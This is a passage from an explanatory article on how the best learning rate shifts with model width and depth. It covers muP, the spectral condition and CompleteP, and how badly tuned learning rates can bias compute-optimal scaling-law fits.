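# Learning-rate transfer across model widths and depths, and how scaling rules bias scaling-law fits

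## Why does the best learning rate change with model size?

The learning rate sets how far a neural network's weights move at each step of training. It is a hyperparameter, which means a developer chooses it before training starts. Its best value depends on the size of the network, and a rate that suits a small language model is often several times too high for a large one. Some ways of setting up a network remove most of this dependence, so a developer can find the best rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This is called learning-rate transfer. It saves money, since hardly anyone can afford to search for the best rate on their largest model. It also affects forecasting because researchers predict the performance of large models by fitting curves to the results of smaller ones, and a badly chosen rate at some sizes distorts those curves.

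### Gradient descent and AdamW

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient $g$ of a weight $w$ is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and each step moves the weight down the slope:

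$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step estimates the gradient from a batch of text, because computing it over the whole dataset would take far too long.

A model with a single weight shows why the learning rate $\eta$ has a best value. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature $h$. The gradient is $hw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h=1$, a rate of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining distance per step, and a rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that $|w|$ grows without limit. If $h=10$, the rates that produce the same behavior are ten times lower. The best rate therefore depends on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, and that response changes with model size.

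Language models are commonly trained with AdamW, which builds on the Adam optimizer (Kingma and Ba, 2014), and seldom with plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and a running average $\hat v$ of their squares, and moves the weight by $\eta\,\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is close to 1 or −1 when the recent gradients have the same sign and similar size, and closer to 0 when they keep changing sign. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels in the ratio. The learning rate is therefore roughly the most that Adam changes any one weight in a step.

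The "W" stands for weight decay, a small pull of every weight towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took this pull out of the gradient, where Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ would weaken it for weights with large gradients, and applied it directly:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} - \lambda w$$

with $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Xu, Li and Lu (2026), in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, describe AdamW as a smoothed version of sign descent, the rule that moves every weight by the same distance $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. That simplification is good enough for the calculation further on.

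### The U-shaped curve

To find the best learning rate for a model, a developer runs a sweep, which means training the same model several times with different rates and plotting the final loss against the logarithm of the rate. The plot is U-shaped. When the rate is too low, the weights move so slowly that training ends before the model has learned enough. When it is too high, the weights overshoot, and at still higher rates training diverges, meaning that the loss rises sharply and does not recover. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) note in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that the loss gets worse gradually below the best rate and sharply above it, so a developer who has to guess does better to guess low.

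The learning rate usually varies within a run, so the horizontal axis shows its peak value. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for example, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues raised the rate over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. A sweep can also miss the best rate if its values are too far apart. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), a sweep over rates of 0.3, 1 and 3 (in that work's own units) missed a minimum that a finer sweep put at about 1.5 to 2.

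### Width, depth and parameter count

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of $n$ numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of $L$ blocks. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. The model's width is $n$, its depth is $L$, and its aspect ratio is $n/L$.

Width and depth together fix the number of weights. A standard block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward layer, which works on each token separately. Attention uses four $n \times n$ matrices. The feedforward layer expands the vector from $n$ to $4n$ numbers and shrinks it back, which takes $8n^2$ weights. That makes $12n^2$ per block and

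$$N = 12\,n^2 L$$

for the model, leaving out the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. Doubling the width quadruples $N$, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

GPT-3, the language model family that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), shows both the formula and the problem. These are four of its eight sizes:

| Model | Width $n$ | Depth $L$ | $12n^2L$ | Learning rate |
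|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 768 | 12 | 85 million | 0.00060 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 1.2 billion | 0.00020 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion | 0.00012 |
| 175B | 12,288 | 96 | 174 billion | 0.00006 |

Embeddings make up most of the gap between 85 and 125 million parameters in the smallest model, but are a negligible share of the largest. The learning rate falls tenfold from the top row to the bottom. OpenAI may not have chosen the best rates, and it also raised the batch size from 0.5 to 3.2 million tokens over the same range, so the column is only a rough guide to how the best rate changes with model size.

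Choices like these were based on rules of thumb. Kaplan and colleagues found that their larger models diverged at learning rates that the smaller ones tolerated, and for most runs they set the rate to $0.003239 - 0.0001395\,\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. They warned that the formula breaks down above 10 billion parameters (it reaches zero at about 12 billion), and suspected that the correct formula would involve the width.

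### Why a fixed rate moves a wide layer further

The usual default is the standard parametrisation (SP). It draws each weight at random with a variance of one over the number of inputs, uses one learning rate for all weights, and makes no correction for model size. Take one output of a hidden layer under SP:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_j x_j$$

where each input $x_j$ has a size of about 1. At the start the weights have random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Most of the $n$ terms cancel, and a sum of $n$ such random terms comes to about $\sqrt{n}\times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$. The output starts at the same size in a narrow layer and a wide one.

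Now take one step of sign descent on an example where the loss would fall if $h$ went up. The gradient of $W_j$ is proportional to $x_j$, so the step raises $W_j$ by $\eta$ where $x_j$ is positive and lowers it by $\eta$ where $x_j$ is negative. Either way the term $W_j x_j$ goes up by $\eta|x_j|$. Nothing cancels this time:

$$\Delta h = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx \eta n$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and a width of 256, the output moves by about 0.26, a quarter of its original size. At a width of 4,096 the same rate moves it by about 4.1, four times its original size, in one step. Each weight has travelled exactly as far as before, but sixteen times as many weights have changed in the same direction. To get the narrow layer's behaviour back, the rate has to fall by a factor of sixteen. Kalra and Barkeshli give the general statement: without a rate proportional to $1/n$, the updates to a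 hidden layer's output grow in proportion to $n$. (They build this $1/n$ into what they call SP, so their SP is already partly corrected.)

The calculation gives an upper limit, because a real batch mixes examples that call for different changes. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the alignment between weight updates and the inputs they act on is low early in training and never complete. The calculation also applies only to layers that sum over the width. The embedding table looks up a vector for each token, so a learning rate that shrinks with $n$ slows its training needlessly. Under SP, the embedding table and the layers that sum over the width must share a single learning rate.

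Measurements show the shift clearly, though its size varies. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which made learning-rate transfer practical, found that the best rate for small image classifiers changed by roughly a factor of ten as their width grew from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest, if it worked at all. Those networks used plain stochastic gradient descent, so they do not test the Adam arithmetic above, but transformers trained with Adam showed the same kind of drift. According to Xu and colleagues, a rate tuned at 512 hidden units is liable to make training diverge or slow markedly at 2,048.

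Depth also affects the best learning rate, because each extra block adds its own change to the same residual stream. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the best rate under SP shifts with depth as well as width. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models grew wider and deeper together with no correction for depth, and the best rate halved, from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. Raising the rate from its optimum to 0.020 increased the loss by 0.023 nats at 8 layers and 0.098 nats at 20, partly because 0.020 is further from the deeper model's optimum. These experiments used MuonH, not AdamW, so the exact figures may not carry over.

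### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

The obvious remedy is a fresh sweep at every size, and at small sizes that is what people do. At full size the cost rules it out. Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to compute the gradients, so the total compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for a model of $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. The largest GPT-3 model, with 300 billion tokens, comes to about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, and a sweep of eight rates would multiply that by eight. OpenAI did not even repeat the run once: after finding a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of the training data, the team judged retraining infeasible because of its cost. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes frontier models in the same terms, as systems that a developer can typically train only once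 at the largest scale.

So developers tune a proxy model, a small version of the target model, and carry the result over. Under SP, copying the learning rate directly does not work. When *Tensor Programs V* tried this on a translation model, using a proxy a quarter as wide as the target, training diverged. One alternative is to sweep several small sizes, fit a formula to the best rates and extrapolate. Kalra and Barkeshli object that such a formula may fail outside the range of the fit, and that the sweeps require a lot of compute. The other alternative is to change the parametrisation, the set of rules for how initialisation and learning rates vary with size, so that the best value of the one number being tuned stays the same across sizes. The best-known example is muP, the maximal update parametrisation. *Tensor Programs V* used it to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model through a 40-million-parameter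 proxy, with 7% of the compute needed for the full training run.

A proxy model can be too small for its best learning rate to transfer well to larger models. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), rates tuned on a 58-million-parameter model were slightly suboptimal at 483 million parameters, but the best rate had roughly stopped changing by 136 million.

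### What a scaling law takes for granted

Small models stand in for large ones in another way. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from model size and data. A widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$\text{Loss} = E + A N^{-a} + B D^{-b}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal model of the data would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only $D$ tokens. All five constants come from the fit.

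Compute-optimal training means choosing $N$ and $D$ to minimise this loss for a given $C$. A larger model leaves fewer tokens, since $D = C/6N$. Substituting that into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the condition $aAN^{-a} = bBD^{-b}$, and from it

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the exponents $a$ and $b$, and $a$ for $p$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $p$ is one half, so a model given a hundred times the compute should have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the tokens, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter the same. If $p$ is higher, more of any added compute should go toward making the model larger.

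We can also estimate $p$ without fitting the whole formula, by using IsoFLOP profiles. Each profile plots final loss against model size for models trained with the same compute budget, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models have too few parameters and larger ones see too few tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each of nine profiles, with budgets between $6\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then took $p$ as the slope of the line through those points on logarithmic axes. Estimates of $p$ have ranged from about 0.5 in their work to 0.73 in that of Kaplan and colleagues. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues attribute this gap partly to optimizer settings that needed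 tuning at each scale.

All of this assumes that $N$ and $D$ determine a run's final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the $N$ term as the shortfall of a "perfectly trained" transformer of that size. Real runs are not perfectly trained, but if every model ended 0.05 nats above its best achievable loss, $E$ would absorb the difference and $p$ would not change. If that gap varies with model size, however, the terms for $N$ and $D$ absorb the variation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that researchers typically examine scaling laws while holding all other factors constant. Holding the learning rate constant is a mistake under SP, because the same rate can be close to ideal for one model in the profile and far too high for another.

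IsoFLOP profiles are shallow enough near their lowest point for a poorly chosen learning rate to matter. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. By their formula for loss against compute, its loss at equal compute would be less than 1% higher, or about 0.02 nats at a loss of 2.5. The overly high learning rate in the 20-layer MuonH model raised the loss by more than four times as much. The two figures come from different set-ups, but an error of that size at one end of an IsoFLOP profile could easily shift its lowest point, and the fitted parabola would look the same as if smaller or larger models were really better.

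## How does muP hold the best learning rate fixed as width grows?

MuP gives each type of layer its own initialisation and learning rate, and scales them with width so that one training step changes a layer's outputs by about the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one. Most of the rules follow from the fact that the contributions of a layer's random initial weights to its output largely cancel, while the contributions of the changes made by training largely add up. These changes therefore have to shrink faster than the initial weights as the layer gets wider.

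### A hidden layer

Suppose a hidden layer computes $h = Wx$, where $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and the entries of $x$ are about 1 in size. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) requires that neither the size of the entries of $h$ nor the amount they change in a training step depend on $n$. A step may change them by 0.1 or by 0.3, depending on the base learning rate, as long as the change is the same at widths 256 and 2,048. If activations grew with width, they would eventually overflow the low-precision number formats that large models need for training. A very wide network would hardly move from its random starting point if the changes shrank with width.

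If the initial weights are independent and random with variance $\sigma^2$, an output $h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ has a variance of about $\sigma^2 n$, so the first requirement gives $\sigma^2 = 1/n$. SP already uses this variance for hidden layers, and muP keeps it. The initial weights also don't make the output blow up once training has adapted $x$ to $W$, because a large random matrix with this variance stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 2.

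One step of sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, changes an output by up to $\eta\sum_j \text{sign}(x_j)\,x_j \approx \eta n$, where $n$ is the width. For hidden layers under Adam, muP sets $\eta = c/n$, which keeps this maximum change at about $c$ at any width.

### Alignment

The sum is largest when the layer sees the same input $x$ that produced the update, but training is useful only if updates also affect inputs the network hasn't seen. For a different input $x'$, the sum is $\sum_j \text{sign}(x_j)\,x'_j$. Its size is about $\sqrt{n}$ if $x$ and $x'$ have nothing in common, but proportional to $n$ if they overlap on average, with a constant that depends on how much they overlap.

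Even with a small overlap, we can more safely ignore the random part of the sum as the layer gets wider. If the overlap is a tenth of its maximum, the aligned part is about 26 at width 256, and the random part is about 16. At width 2,048, the aligned part is about 205 and the random part about 45. *Tensor Programs V* argues that a layer's input activations during training are generally correlated with those that produced its earlier updates, and treats the uncorrelated case as a rare exception.

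Yang and colleagues measured weight updates in small image classifiers with 300 units per hidden layer. Even for large batches, an update had fewer than 10 effective directions, out of the 300 independent directions that averaging over many examples could have produced. Its alignment with the incoming activations did not fall much as the batch grew. These results cover only plain gradient updates in small networks, and there is evidence that the alignment does not last through a long training run.

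### The embedding and output layers

An embedding lookup does not sum over the width $n$, so changing one entry of the table by $\eta$ changes one activation by $\eta$, whatever $n$ is. The initial variance and the Adam learning rate can therefore stay constant as $n$ grows.

The output layer turns the last activations into logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Take one logit, $f = \sum_j V_j x_j$. Updates to $V$ align with $x$ just as in a hidden layer, so the Adam rate again has to fall as $1/n$. muP starts each $V_j$ at a size of $1/n$, which means a variance of $1/n^2$. A variance of $1/n$ would give a logit of size 1 at the start, but the logit would then change too much during training. The gradient with respect to $x_j$ is proportional to $V_j$, so training pushes each $x_j$ up or down according to the sign of $V_j$, and under the hidden-layer rules each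 $x_j$ moves by an amount that doesn't depend on width. With $V_j$ of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, these movements would change the logit by about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$.

muP also makes the initial logits shrink towards zero as the network widens, so a narrow proxy model starts with noticeably random predictions while a wide target does not. *Tensor Programs V* therefore recommends setting the output weights to zero at the start, which it found brought the best hyperparameters of narrow and wide models closer together.

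### Plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent, unlike Adam, does not divide out the size of the gradient, so its learning-rate rules also depend on how that size changes with width. The gradient of the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i$. Under muP the output weights have size $1/n$, and so does $g_i$, because it reaches the hidden layer through them. Each hidden weight therefore moves by about $\eta/n$, and the $n$ aligned contributions add up to $\eta$, so the hidden learning rate can stay constant. Embedding weights also have gradients of size $1/n$, but they need to move by a constant amount, so their rate has to grow as $n$. Output weights have gradients of size 1, and their rate has to fall as $1/n$.

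The complete rules are as follows. Each entry gives only the dependence on width and leaves out a constant factor.

| | Embedding | Hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, SP | $1$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Initial variance, muP | $1$ | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Adam learning rate, SP | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Adam learning rate, muP | $1$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Gradient descent learning rate, SP | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
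| Gradient descent learning rate, muP | $n$ | $1$ | $1/n$ |

Biases and the adjustable gains in normalisation layers follow the embedding column, because neither sums over the width. Transformers also need a change to their attention layers, which score how relevant one token is to another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, each with $d$ entries. Transformers usually divide this score by $\sqrt{d}$, which suits unrelated vectors. But training makes queries and keys correlated, so the dot product grows in proportion to $d$, and muP divides by $d$ instead.

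Published versions of the table differ because the same rule can be written in several ways. Under Adam, multiplying a layer's output by a fixed factor while dividing its initial weights and learning rate by the same factor leaves training unchanged. For example, *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives output weights a constant variance and a constant Adam learning rate, and multiplies the logits by $1/n$. This equivalent form is convenient for the many transformers that use a single table of weights for both the embedding and the output.

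### From width 256 to width 2,048

Suppose we sweep learning rates at width 256 and find that 0.001 works best with Adam. If we use 256 as the base width, muP and SP are the same at that width, and the factors of $n$ that separate them become factors of $n/256$. At width 2,048, this ratio is 8.

| | Width 256 | Width 2,048, muP | Width 2,048, SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
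| Hidden learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 0.001 |
| Output learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 0.001 |
| Typical initial hidden weight | 0.0625 | 0.0221 | 0.0221 |
| Typical initial output weight | 0.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.0221 |
| Largest change in a hidden activation per step | 0.26 | 0.26 | 2.05 |

The last row assumes perfect alignment. Under SP, a developer could lower the single rate to 0.000125, which would bring the hidden layers back to 0.26, but then the embeddings would also move only an eighth as far per step. Because of this compromise, a transformer of width 8,192 in *Tensor Programs V* had a higher loss under SP than under muP, even at SP's best learning rate.

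The same work measured how much a transformer's logits, attention scores and embeddings changed over the first four Adam steps. Under SP, the changes in logits and attention scores grew with width, while those in the embeddings did not. Under muP, all three changed by a similar amount at every width. This comparison, called a "coordinate check", is now a common way to test whether muP has been implemented correctly.

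In a sweep reported in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, the best learning rate for a pure transformer under SP fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.001 at 512 and 0.0003 at 1,024. Under muP, the best base learning rate was 1.0 at all three widths. The paper divides this base rate by the full width, so 1.0 means a hidden-layer rate of about 0.004 at width 256. Neighbouring rates in the sweep were about three times apart and each run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the sweep could have missed a modest drift under muP.

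### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues found a way to state the rules for all layers at once. The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\lVert W \rVert$, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, their condition is

$$\lVert W \rVert \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \Delta W \rVert \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

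where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights after a step. A vector with $n$ entries of size 1 has length $\sqrt{n}$, so a layer has to turn an input of length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ into an output of length $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$. The condition gives it just the right amount of stretch.

In general, a spectral norm is only an upper limit on how much a matrix stretches a vector, and most vectors are stretched less. It is the right measure here because the weight updates align with the inputs. A gradient step on a single example has the form $\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,x^{\top}$, which stretches vectors in the direction of $x$ the most. The initial weights don't need this alignment, since a random matrix stretches a typical vector nearly as much as the vector it stretches most.

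For a square hidden layer the ratio is 1, so the initial weights and the update should both have a spectral norm that does not depend on width. At width 2,048, a typical initial weight is 0.022, while an update with a spectral norm of 1 can have entries as small as 0.0005. These entries are about 45 times smaller than the initial weights, but the update has a comparable effect on the layer's output because the contributions of its entries add up. The weights of a wide network can therefore barely move in training when measured entry by entry, but move substantially when measured by spectral norm.

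The condition also replaces the table's three learning rates under gradient descent with a single rule, $\eta \propto n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$. Because the vocabulary has a fixed size, the learning rate scales as $n$ for the embedding, 1 for a hidden layer and $1/n$ for the output. The derivation assumes that the batch size does not grow with width and that the updates from different examples do not cancel exactly.

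Chickering and colleagues point out that the condition on weights is stricter than the original requirement on activations. After a step, a layer's output changes for two reasons:

$$\Delta h \approx \Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x$$

A layer's output $h$ changes during training because both its weights and its inputs change. Even if $\Delta W$ is much too small, $h$ still changes by an amount that stays constant as width grows, because the earlier layers are learning. A coordinate check on the activations would therefore miss a layer that learns almost nothing. muP rules this out by requiring "maximal" updates, meaning that each layer's weights should move as far as they can, in terms of scaling with width, without making the activations blow up.

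### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can be stable at large width and still fail this test. The best-known example is the neural tangent parametrisation (NTP), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. NTP divides each weight matrix by the square root of its number of inputs in the forward pass. This is equivalent to using SP's initial weights with a gradient descent learning rate proportional to $1/n$.

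This makes the change in a hidden layer's activations shrink as width grows. The output weights have size $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so do the gradients $g_i$ that come back through them. Each hidden weight therefore moves by about $1/n \times 1/\sqrt{n}$, and $n$ aligned contributions add up to a change of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each activation. Going from width 256 to 2,048 cuts that change by a factor of about 2.8, and at infinite width it disappears.

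The network can still fit its training data, even though no single hidden feature changes much. Each of the $n$ activations changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the direction that helps, and an output weight of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ multiplies it, so the prediction changes by $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. The network acts like a linear model on the random features it started with, whereas under muP the features themselves keep changing, which is called feature learning.

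Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every parametrisation for gradient descent that sets initial weights, learning rates and layer multipliers by powers of the width $n$. They proved that if training neither blows up nor leaves the network's predictions unchanged, then in the infinite-width limit the network either learns features or follows the kernel regime, but never both. SP with a constant learning rate blows up. Lowering the rate to $1/n$ prevents this but puts SP in the kernel regime, along with NTP. These results apply only in the limit, and SP networks of ordinary width do learn features.

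If a layer stops learning at infinite width, its learning rate has no effect in the limit, although it does in a small network, so the small network is a poor guide to tuning the large one. *Tensor Programs V* argues on these grounds that muP is the only parametrisation of this type that allows hyperparameters to transfer. Under muP, the curve of loss against base learning rate approaches a limiting curve as the network widens, so networks close to that limit should have nearly the same best rate.

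Learning-rate transfer is only useful if the best rate settles at widths where the loss is still improving. If the whole curve of loss against learning rate had already reached its limit at width 256, a network of width 4,096 would be no better. In practice, the best rate does seem to settle while the loss is still improving, but the derivation of muP doesn't explain why, as the paper acknowledges.

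### From infinite networks to GPT-3

Yang and Hu mainly wanted a theory of very wide networks that could account for pretraining, which works because networks learn useful features. One of their tests used Word2Vec, an early method for learning word embeddings. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into two groups in the muP limit, and finite networks came closer to the muP result as they got wider. In an experiment with image classifiers, the highest usable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under SP and stayed constant under muP, which hinted at muP's later use in tuning language models.

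*Tensor Programs V* worked out the rules for Adam and turned them into a tuning method called muTransfer. Yang and Littwin later gave the mathematical theory for Adam and similar optimizers in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023). With these rules, the image classifiers whose best rate had shifted tenfold under SP kept the same best rate from width 128 to width 8,192. On a translation model, 64 trials with a quarter-width proxy used as much compute as 5 trials at full size and led to a slightly better median score (35.3 BLEU against 35.0). For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, tuning a 13-million-parameter proxy used about as much compute as training BERT-large once and reduced BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. The proxy was shallower as well as narrower than BERT-large, so this test went beyond what the theory covers.

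In another experiment, the team applied the rules in reverse by giving transformers of width 256 the layer-by-layer settings that correspond to much wider SP networks. The narrow networks became unstable at the same learning rates as the wide ones. This is good evidence that the instability of wide SP networks comes from how their weights and updates scale.

The largest test was the transfer to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Its 40-million-parameter proxy kept all 32 blocks and shrank the width from 4,096 to 256. The team sampled learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, along with an initialisation scale and several multipliers, in 467 runs. Of these, 350 used 4 billion tokens, 117 used 16 billion, and about a fifth of the total diverged. The learning rate and the initialisation scale mattered most, and the team settled on a rate of 0.006. Altogether the proxies processed 3.27 trillion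 tokens, so the search cost

$$\frac{40\text{ million} \times 3.27\text{ trillion}}{6.7\text{ billion} \times 300\text{ billion}} \approx 6.5\%$$

of the full training run, which the paper rounds to 7%.

The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tasks. Some of the 0.05-nat improvement probably came from other differences between the two runs. The baseline mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions. The muP model had a different learning-rate schedule, and the team trained it in 32-bit arithmetic because it kept diverging in 16-bit. Nobody ran a sweep at 6.7 billion parameters, so the result shows that the transferred settings were good, but not whether they were the best.

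In a test that used less compute but covered a larger range of widths, the team trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 on GPT-3's data, using the same hyperparameters for every width. At nearly every point in training, the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones. Under SP, this ordering often does not hold.

### A proof for linear networks

For several years the case for transfer rested on experiments and on the argument about limiting curves. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof, for a much simpler network:

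$$f(x) = V^{\top} W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 W_0\, x$$

This is a linear multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers without the usual nonlinear functions between them. It can only represent linear functions of $x$, but its loss is still a complicated function of its weights because it depends on the product of the matrices. Hayou trains it on squared error with full-batch gradient descent and updates only the hidden matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$.

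Let $\eta_n$ be the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss after $t$ steps at width $n$. Hayou defines transfer to mean that $\eta_n$ converges to a positive number as $n$ grows. Requiring a positive limit excludes the case where $\eta_n$ converges to zero, since a model can't train with a learning rate of zero.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see after one step. Each hidden matrix has become $W_\ell - \eta G_\ell$, where $G_\ell$ is its gradient. Multiplying out the product shows that the network's output is a polynomial in $\eta$, with powers up to $\eta^L$. Under muP, the coefficients of $\eta^2$ and all higher powers vanish as the network widens, and so does the initial output. Only the term in $\eta$ survives. With a single training example $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $d$ entries, the output after the step approaches

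$$f(x) = \eta\, L k\, y, \qquad k = \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{d}$$

The loss is then a parabola in $\eta$ that reaches zero at $\eta = 1/(Lk)$, which does not depend on width. For larger datasets the formula is longer but the reasoning is the same, and Hayou shows that the best rate at finite width differs from its infinite-width limit by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In this setting, SP differs from muP only in the variance of the output weights, which is $1/n$ in SP and $1/n^2$ in muP. This difference makes the coefficient of $\eta$ grow with $n$, and Hayou proves that the best learning rate goes to zero as $n$ grows. In simulations, the best rate fell roughly as $1/n$.

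Later steps are harder to analyze because the gradient at the second step depends on the weights after the first, and therefore on $\eta$. The degree of the polynomial grows quickly, the higher powers no longer vanish, and there is no simple formula for the minimum. Hayou instead uses a theorem from Yang and Hu's work to show that every coefficient converges to a fixed number as width grows. The loss curves therefore converge to a limiting curve, which has its minimum at a nonzero, finite learning rate. If that minimum is unique, the best learning rates converge to that rate.

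Beyond the first training step, the result doesn't establish how fast the best learning rate converges as width grows. This matters in practice because tuning at width 256 only helps if the best rate has nearly settled by that width. Hayou's one-step simulations, at widths from 128 to 8,192, followed the $1/\sqrt{n}$ prediction up to about 1,024 and then converged faster, which remains unexplained.

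The proof's setting also differs greatly from language-model training. Under gradient descent, the hidden learning rate is constant in both SP and muP, so the proof has no bearing on the $1/n$ rule for Adam. Small networks with nonlinear layers and Adam did show a stable best rate in Hayou's experiments, but these used synthetic data and at most 100 steps. The theorem also holds the number of steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas in real training the number of steps is usually much larger than the width. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, had a width of 12,288 and would have needed about 94,000 steps at its full batch size of 3.2 million tokens.

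The best learning rate after one step, $1/(Lk)$, no longer depends on the width, but it does depend on the number of hidden layers, $L$. Tripling the depth cuts the best rate to a third. In experiments with 3, 9 and 27 layers, Hayou found that the best rate stayed the same as the width changed and fell as the network got deeper.

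## What has to change as depth grows?

muP holds the best learning rate steady as a network gets wider, but not as it gets deeper. The usual remedy is to shrink what each block adds to the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after $\ell$ blocks and $F_\ell$ is the computation inside the next one, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks and $\alpha$ is the depth exponent. An ordinary transformer has $\alpha = 0$. In a network of 64 blocks, an exponent of 0.5 multiplies each block's output by 1/8, and an exponent of 1 multiplies it by 1/64. Researchers who derive these rules agree that $\alpha$ should lie between 0.5 and 1, but they have disagreed about which end of that range suits transformers. (In a transformer, the attention and feedforward layers each add their own output to the stream, which makes $2L$ additions. The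 factor of 2 doesn't affect the scaling.)

### Stability before training

The blocks start with independent random weights, so their contributions to the residual stream partly cancel. A sum of $L$ random contributions of size $L^{-\alpha}$ comes to about $\sqrt{L} \times L^{-\alpha} = L^{1/2-\alpha}$, which stays bounded as the network deepens only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.5.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, the paper that introduced CompleteP, work this out for blocks made of one weight matrix and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With an initial weight variance of $1/n$, the whole network multiplies the mean square of the residual stream by

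$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{2L^{2\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

For 64 blocks this is nearly 200 billion at $\alpha = 0$, 1.65 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.008 at $\alpha = 1$.

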